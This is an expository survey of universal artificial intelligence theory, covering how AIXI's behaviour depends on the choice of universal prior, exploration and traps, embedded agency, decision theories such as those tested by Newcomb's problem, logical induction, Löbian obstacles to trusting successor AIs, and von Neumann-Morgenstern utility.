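The symbol ⊕ means flipping the actions in a wherever the key s has a 1. As s runs through all the keys, a ⊕ s runs through every possible action sequence, whatever a is. The sum is therefore the same for every a, so the agent expects the same percepts no matter what it does.

For example, suppose the agent lives for one cycle and has one hypothesis about U, that action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. Key 0 leaves these rewards as they are, and key 1 swaps them. The two keys are equally likely, so each action has an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that lives longer may work out some of the earlier key bits, but each cycle has its own bit, so this doesn't help it choose the next action. Every policy is optimal, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines what the agent does.

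#### The dogmatic prior

For the dogmatic prior, choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever from the first action that departs from it. Leike and Hutter combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight through ξ, so ξ′ counts as a universal prior. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

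With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.91 to ν, in which deviating from π means receiving no reward ever again, and about 0.09 to the ordinary mixture ξ. On a value scale from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (the maximum reward in every future cycle), deviating is therefore worth at most 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same predictions, so the value of continuing is the value under ξ alone. If that value is 0.12, the agent continues, even if another policy would earn 1. It can deviate only once the value it expects from π has fallen to 0.1 or below.

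As long as the agent follows π, experience can't change its belief. ν and ξ predict the same percepts along π, so no observation there can favour either one, and the probability stays at 0.91 even after a million cycles. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3, which is well above ε, so the agent keeps following π even though guessing by coin toss would get half the bits right.

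*Bad Universal Priors* also shows, more generally, that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones throughout the agent's lifetime. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike adds a third construction, the Gödel prior, which stops a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence and Pareto optimality

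Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy π as its value averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

AIXI gets the highest possible intelligence score if the scorer uses AIXI's own universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that the score can otherwise be almost anything. On an ordinary machine, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores close to the minimum. An ordinary AIXI can also score badly if the scorer's prior is chosen to work against it. For example, an environment could give a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. If the scorer's prior puts 99% of its weight on that environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Some choices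 of the scorer's prior even give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum.

Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the choice of policy either. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove the same of every policy. To dominate a policy π, a rival must do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so there must be a history after which the two first act differently. Some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. π does better than the rival in that environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it.

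Genewein and colleagues still describe the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", and they call AIXI optimal because no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior. Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this, but it is a weaker claim than it seems, because the prior depends on a choice of machine. Even if first principles favour halving the weight for each extra bit, they don't determine which machine to count the bits on. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though one that may still serve as a gold standard.

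### Could a designer just avoid contrived machines?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose either machine by accident. Leike and Hutter call both unnatural. The machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of m bits or fewer, and each agent lifetime requires a different machine. The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight (about 91% at ε = 0.1) on a single hand-written threat. An ordinary programming language would presumably give that threat a tiny weight, and a similar weight to the opposite possibility, that deviating earns the maximum reward forever.

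But ruling out contrived machines in general requires a definition of "contrived", and nobody has a satisfactory one. A natural proposal is to fix a respectable reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. This test would exclude dogmas that are complicated to state, but simple ones could get through. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits at ε = 0.1. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the policy π and the number ε on top of some fixed overhead, and this description is short if π is "always do nothing". The test also leaves open which reference machine to use.

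In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he let universal machines simulate one another, giving higher probability to simulations that need shorter compilers. He looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that this process would leave unchanged. It would have given the highest probabilities to the machines that are easiest for others to simulate, but he found that no such distribution exists.

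Averaging over the machines doesn't settle the matter either, because the average needs its own weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor that puts a prior over the machines themselves. If that prior includes all universal machines, the resulting class of predictors is equivalent to Solomonoff's original class. So if some subclass of these predictors has properties desirable for induction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights on universal machines. This narrows the search for natural machines but doesn't identify one.

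An unlucky choice of machine is only part of the problem. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally on average in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not. Leike and Hutter say that acting on any universal prior leads to too little exploration. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting them before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and may never gather the evidence that would correct it.

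### Exploration, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced two standards for judging the result. Both compare the value of the agent's policy at each point with the value of the best policy available from that point on:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment.
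- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time shrinks to zero, so that it may go on exploring for ever as long as it does so less and less often.

Neither standard depends on the universal machine. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable agent can meet either of them.

Exploring at random with a falling probability is not enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may miss features of its environment that show themselves more and more rarely. They review three agents that do better:

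- The Thompson sampling agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. It is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. It is also weakly asymptotically optimal.
- Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is geometric or similar.

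In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible to meet, based on Lattimore and Hutter's proof. But Inq, an agent that chooses at random when to explore, meets it with probability 1.

Thompson sampling can break a dogma by leading the agent to test it. At ε = 0.1, the agent picks an environment from the ordinary mixture about 9% of the time, and sooner or later it will pick one where the best policy departs from π. If the agent then departs and earns any reward at all, this refutes the threat and rules out ν. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding Thompson sampling to AIXI for this reason. If the threat is real, however, the agent loses all its future reward by departing, and it has no way to find out without trying. Optimism, another remedy that Leike and Hutter mention, has the agent act on the most favourable hypotheses it still considers possible.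 Cohen and colleagues note that this gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments, and it presumably offers even less protection against a real trap.

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal, because it is compared only with the best policy from its current situation. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which introduced Inq, gives the example of an agent that destroys itself in the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on. No policy could do better from there, so the agent is asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, says that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so much that it eventually falls into one. According to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely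 to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises this worry. They assume that the environment never offers near-maximum reward for ever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself. Such a restriction would largely incapacitate a capable agent in the real world. The result holds because the agent has to try everything infinitely often. If each opportunity carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

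Many results in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Under that assumption, a Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in fully observable environments, even without extra exploration. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

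A less ambitious goal is for the agent to perform at least as well as a mentor in the limit. An agent called Mentee achieves this by leaving exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, and in the limit it almost never defers. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives bounds for a similar scheme. Its agent spends on the order of T^(2/3) log T of its first T steps watching a mentor explore, a share that shrinks towards zero as T grows, and it hands over control for safety only a constant number of times. One of the paper's guarantees still depends on the weight that the agent's prior gives to the true environment. The designer must also choose a mentor who knows the dangers that the agent is not allowed to discover for itself.

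### Neth's dilemma

Even for a pure predictor, the invariance theorem is less reassuring once someone has to build the predictor. Solomonoff's prior is not computable, but its defenders reply that computable approximations exist. They also answer the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine, arguing that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth argues that these replies are in tension because computable approximations do not always converge.

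Someone who answers the charge of incomputability with a computable approximation can't rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless. An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows why. For any computable predictor p, we can construct a sequence that p never learns by choosing, at each step, a bit to which p gives a probability of no more than 0.5. The sequence is computable because p is, so another computable predictor could include its rule among its hypotheses and soon predict it perfectly. The two predictors would then disagree forever about the same data.

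Sterkenburg endorses this point and goes further. He argues that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. The advice to approximate the ideal then seems to amount to including as many hypotheses as possible. He applies the same criticism to recent work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that random settings of a neural network's parameters tend to produce functions with short descriptions under a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be significant as evidence of one particular bias that suits real-world data, but he does not accept it as an approach to a single universal prior.

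### What remains for the designer to choose

If the world is computable and the aim is to predict it, theory settles the form of a good prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight and is updated by Bayes' rule. The designer still has to choose the weights and decide whether to assume that the world is computable. For an ideal predictor, a poor choice of weights leads to a finite, though possibly very large, number of mistakes. An agent may never recover from a poor choice, because its prior also determines which evidence it collects. The designer therefore has to examine with particular care what the prior implies about actions the agent hasn't tried, and decide how much danger the agent may accept to find out whether those beliefs are true.

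## Choosing how the agent decides and reasons about itself

Even with a well-chosen prior, AIXI is outside the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. A real AI runs on a chip inside the world it is trying to predict, so its designer has to decide how the agent represents itself and what it should suppose when it considers an action.

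### Where the equation stops fitting

The AIXI formula has the agent pick the best action at every future cycle, so it assumes the agent will keep following that formula. Suppose a technician plans to replace the AI's software at noon. AIXI can consider an environment that stops responding to its actions at noon, but none of its hypotheses describes AIXI itself as something a technician could change.

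AIXI can't appear in its own hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a program and no program can compute AIXI's actions. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, this matters when the world contains a second AIXI, because the true environment is then missing from the hypotheses and the usual guarantee that predictions become accurate no longer applies.

Soares and Fallenstein call the missing theory naturalised induction. Solomonoff could count any program as a possible environment because his predictor was separate from whatever it predicted. An embedded agent should consider only environments that contain it. Nobody has a general method for identifying which environments contain a given algorithm, or an agreed way to measure how simple those environments are.

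### What Wyeth and Hutter could prove

The most direct repair is to let the universal prior predict the whole record, including the agent's own actions. Researchers usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter, who call the repaired agent joint AIXI, tried to prove that it fails.

Joint AIXI predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history and on the action it is considering, so the action counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the first gives action X a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. When joint AIXI considers doing X, it predicts the results as if the first hypothesis had a weight of 0.9. Ordinary AIXI would leave both weights at 0.5, because its hypotheses treat actions as inputs and do not predict them.

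Joint AIXI might be expected to fail because its actions come from a calculation harder than any its hypotheses can perform, so the usual guarantee of accurate prediction doesn't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their environment is about the simplest possible: the action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. Using an earlier theorem on predicting selected bits of a sequence, they proved that for some sequences of actions joint AIXI's model never properly learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because one of its programs is "the reward copies the action".

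This does not prove that joint AIXI fails when it chooses for itself. The damaging sequences are not computable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

The failure also depends on how the designer handles the probability missing from a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter confirmed the failure when the universal prior's predictions are left unscaled and an adversary chooses the actions. If the designer scales the predictions to add up to 1, the joint model learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even with an adversary choosing the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

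### Agents that predict themselves

An older repair, reflective AIXI, adds a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a self-improving agent.

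*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 proposal by researchers at Google and elsewhere, treats each hypothesis as a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Agents that predict one another can end up revising their hypotheses endlessly. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add the new policy, which may change agent 2's best policy, and so on. The proposal avoids this with a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself. The predictor is constructed so that all the predictions are consistent from the start. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning.

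In this framework, an agent can learn something about others from what it knows about itself. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and so does a world containing another agent with the same policy. A program describing both can reuse the shared code, so it might need only 1,050 bits. A prior that treated the agent and the world as independent would give the pair a weight of about 2^−2000, while the universal prior would give it about 2^−1050. The proposal includes a proof that a universal prior always links agent and world in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

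Several choices remain for the designer:

- The strength of the link between two agents depends on the universal machine and on how the designer encodes programs as strings of bits.
- Agents predict each other consistently only if they all use the same oracle, which somebody has to choose and share.
- The ideal agent is incomputable, and any practical approximation will probably leave the true universe out of its hypotheses. Nobody knows how much of the benefit would survive.
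- A dogmatic prior can still trap the agent, which may now take merely departing from its current policy as strong evidence of living in a low-reward universe. The proposal proves that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy the agent's best response.

The designer also has to choose a decision rule. The agent has a model that predicts its own actions, and the rule determines how it uses that model to work out what would happen if it took each one. Everitt and colleagues worked out causal and evidential extensions, and the Google proposal uses one of the evidential ones. This choice makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it suits present-day AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions from outside. These are reasons to prefer the rule, but they do not prove that it is correct.

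### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for decision rules is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the agents who take only the opaque box and 99% of those who take both.

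Evidential decision theory evaluates each action by conditioning on it, as one would on a piece of news:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same 99% predictor and gets the same $990,000.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The predictor has already filled or not filled the opaque box, so the agent gives some probability p to its containing the million and uses the same p for both actions:

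- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead for every p, and the predictor's accuracy drops out of the comparison.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is R, an evidential agent prefers one box when R × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when R exceeds 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to answer philosophers who have dismissed the problem as science fiction. A predictor that used ordinary statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough for the two theories to recommend different choices.

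*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome, counting its effects everywhere the function is computed. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent's decision procedure, the output determines both the prediction and the choice, so the agent takes one box.

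The case for considering other copies is clearest when an AI plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. An agent using causal decision theory defects, because defecting gives it more points whatever the other copy does. But identical deterministic programs given identical inputs can't act differently, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Agents using evidential or functional decision theory cooperate and get 3 each.

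### Why counting the money does not settle it

A natural way to choose between the theories is to see which agents end up richest. The table shows what happens to 1,000 agents who take one box and 1,000 who take two.

| Choice | Payoff if the opaque box is full | Payoff if it is empty | Average over 1,000 such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

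One-boxers earn more on average, but two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains. An evidential theorist compares the averages. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that evidential agents almost always leave as millionaires and causal agents almost never do. A causal theorist replies that the two groups faced different boxes. Nearly all the one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them before they chose, and each of them gave up $1,000. On this view, a fair comparison keeps the contents of the box the same. Which comparison is fair depends on the question the theories disagree about, which is whether an action should get credit for what it is evidence of or only for what it causes.

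More test cases don't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares report that functional agents do better than causal agents on Newcomb's problem and better than evidential agents on the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may give up smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, although quitting does nothing for its health. Functional agents also do better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who can read people's intentions will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she is going to pay him once they reach town. Causal and evidential agents would not pay, because by then they are safe and paying gains them nothing, so the driver leaves them in the desert.

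These results depend on which problems are included. If they included a predictor who gives a million dollars to every agent that would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, causal agents would do better. A one-boxer would object that this rewards a type of agent regardless of what it does now, but causal theorists make much the same objection to Newcomb's problem. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence had a similar weakness, because its ranking of agents changed with the weights on the environments.

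Each theory still has a serious argument in its favour. The argument for causal theory is that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. Neal adds that one-boxing becomes less appealing once people think through a realistic prediction mechanism in detail.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the best argument for evidential theory, at least for an AI. Causal theory models a choice as an intervention from outside the system, which is correct if the agent is outside it. But an embedded agent's deliberation is a process within the universe, so cutting the links between its choice and everything else discards accurate information. The evidential model is also easier to obtain. *Characterising Decision Theories* points out that one can estimate it by observing similar agents in the same situation. The smoking lesion is still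 a problem for evidential theory, because the information in that case is accurate but acting on it seems pointless.

Functional theory gives the intuitive answer in all three cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list, but it is the least finished. It requires the agent to work out what else would be different if its deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't actually give. Soares and Fallenstein, who want a theory of this kind, admit that nobody has made such "logical counterfactuals" precise. They ask whether the same algorithm written in another programming language counts as a copy, and what to do about a program that agrees with the agent only 98% of the time. The answers also matter in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on the agent's age and school grades, it doesn't seem to be computing the agent's decision function, and a functional agent would presumably take both boxes.

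Neal's argument about near-perfect prediction brings the theories closer to agreement. He argues that a predictor could be this accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares only about the money the original receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so even a causal agent takes one box.

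Neal calls this scenario fantastic for people, but it is less so for an AI, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it. An AI that used causal decision theory and took its own copies into account might therefore act like one that used functional decision theory in many practical cases. The theories would still disagree about weaker predictors, and philosophers have not reached a consensus after fifty-seven years of debate. Unless the AI can choose between the theories itself later, its designer has to choose one.

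### Uncertainty about logic

Under any of these theories, an agent may have to predict the results of computations that it has no time to run, including its own. Standard probability theory doesn't allow the agent to be uncertain about those results. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and an agent knows how to calculate that digit but hasn't done so. "The digit is a 7" follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so the agent must already be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

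*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%. A theorem prover outputs more theorems each day. Traders place orders based on the prices so far, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices.

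Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem prover announces the result, then gains 50 cents a day forever. More generally, a trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it is consistent, under the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems announced so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

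A trader can improve the prices without understanding the sentences. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, the trader can buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. The rules also cover sentences about the market itself, such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

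#### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many desirable properties follow. For example, if a program can efficiently generate a list of theorems, the reasoner's price for the nth theorem on day n must approach $1, even if each proof takes far longer to find. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares at, say, 95 cents and earn 5 cents on each one when its proof arrived. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the probability the reasoner assigns on day n to the nth digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

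Other guarantees hold only for the prices that the reasoner would reach after infinite time. Every theorem then has a probability of 1 and every contradiction 0, and a conclusion is never less probable than a statement that implies it. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Its price can't fall to 0 because a trader could then buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay $1.

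These results give no guarantee about how good the prices will be on a given day, and an embedded agent that has to act next week may need one. The day-by-day properties are asymptotic too, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they have "uncomputable convergence bounds". They also prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so a reasoner could have absurd beliefs for a million days and still be a logical inductor.

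The user still has several ingredients to choose:

- the formal language and the axioms, such as those of ordinary arithmetic or set theory
- the theorem prover, and so the order in which theorems arrive
- the traders that count as efficient, since a stricter limit makes the inductor faster but less perceptive
- an algorithm that meets the criterion, since many different sequences of prices do

The algorithm does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about first. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical. They compare its role to that of Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which inspired useful methods.

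### Trusting a successor

An AI that rewrites its own code or builds a better AI has to judge a reasoner more capable than itself. It can't work out everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein argue that present-day methods might verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would have to be trusted on more abstract grounds. The problem also affects an agent that never builds a successor. Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so keeping its own goals stable is much the same task as building a successor that shares them.

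A cautious AI might demand a proof that its successor is safe. Suppose the successor acts only when it can prove the action is safe. The parent AI could then try to argue, "My successor reasons as I do and my reasoning is sound, so whatever it proves safe is safe." Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this argument. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic: if the system proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.

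To trust a successor that uses the same logical system, the parent must prove statements such as "if it is provable that pressing the red button is safe, then pressing it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the parent's system would then also prove that pressing the button is safe. The same argument works for every action, however dangerous, so a parent with a sound system can't have this general trust in such a successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

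The parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way. An agent that uses T₂ can trust a successor that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀, but the chain ends there. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the general pattern. Each generation must use a weaker theory than the last, whereas a self-improving agent needs the theories to get stronger.

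Löb's theorem can also cause trouble for an agent reasoning about its own choices. Suppose an agent always performs an action if it finds a proof that it will. Its logical system can prove this from the agent's program, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent performs the action, even if the action is foolish. *Achilles Heels* calls such proofs spurious. An agent prepared to defy proofs about its own behaviour avoids them but has other problems.

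Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The parent then uses it as an assistant that proves theorems, a form of trust that Weaver's formal methods can handle. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Weaver thinks some such restriction is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally.

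*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Löb's theorem depends on assumptions that sound harmless, for example that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It offers two replacements that avoid this problem while keeping what it calls a defensible model of knowledge and belief. An agent that uses either replacement can't make some inference that the standard logics allow.

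Logical inductors avoid the paradoxes by using probabilities. They learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones, which is close to the trust a parent agent needs in a successor that is itself after more thought. But this trust develops only over time, with no useful bound on how long it takes. It also covers only beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still have the wrong goals.

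Hibbard doubts that proof is the right standard for an agent in the physical world. Before it can prove anything about its environment, the agent has to assume a prior over environments and some reliability in its own memory, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practical agents will mostly reason with probabilities, but report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. They also expect an AI to need something like formal proof for its riskiest decisions, such as changes to its own code. Hibbard's objection has less force there, because an agent can prove theorems about a program's code in a way it can't about the weather or a human operator.

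## Writing the goal as a formula

An agent's designer has to write a goal as well as a prior and a decision rule, because neither determines what the agent should aim for. The usual starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

### The utility theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the theorem for an agent that compares gambles over histories, where a gamble is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

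- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever the odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

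If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An agent that breaks any of the conditions has no such function.

The continuity condition also lets us measure utility. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We can assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7.

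The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Utilities of 5, 75 and 105 would lead to the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. But 0, 0.5 and 1 would describe a different person, who would swap the banana for an even chance of the apple. So a utility has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that such numbers, like a reward of 7, matter only through the preferences they represent.

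The four conditions require only that preferences be consistent, so an agent that wants people to flourish and an agent that wants as much gravel as possible can both meet them. The theorem also assumes that the designer has already done the hard part, because completeness requires her to decide how every pair of gambles compares. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable. If a designer has no view on how much mercy is worth a given loss of justice, her formula will still imply one.

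### Must a capable AI have a utility function?

Some researchers argue that any sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with an apple again, three pennies poorer. A highly capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so its preferences should meet the four conditions.

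This argument has several problems. Philosophers have constructed sure losses for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not for agents that violate continuity. The closest case, which may be odd but isn't a sure loss, is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster and the same penny to avoid a 0.001% risk or any smaller one.

A capable AI also might not avoid every possible sure loss. Such a loss does harm only if someone is able and willing to inflict it. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Perfect consistency is also hard to achieve, because working out which action maximises expected utility is intractable if the agent's picture of the world is detailed enough. Engineers could instead spend the effort on making the AI better at something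 else.

Even if the conclusion were true, it would predict nothing by itself, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The fruit trader's behaviour maximises one that values a banana most at one moment, a carrot most at the next and an apple most after that. Prediction requires knowing something about the utility function, which the theorem doesn't provide.

These objections concern predictions about AIs in general. A designer can still choose to build an expected-utility maximiser, but the objections imply that she doesn't have to. If she does, she can't give it any goal that breaks one of the four conditions.

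### What a reward per step can express

Agents like AIXI pursue rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that this is trivially true of any goal with a utility function over histories, because each step's reward can be set to the resulting change in utility. But such a reward may depend on the whole history so far, while most practical work uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

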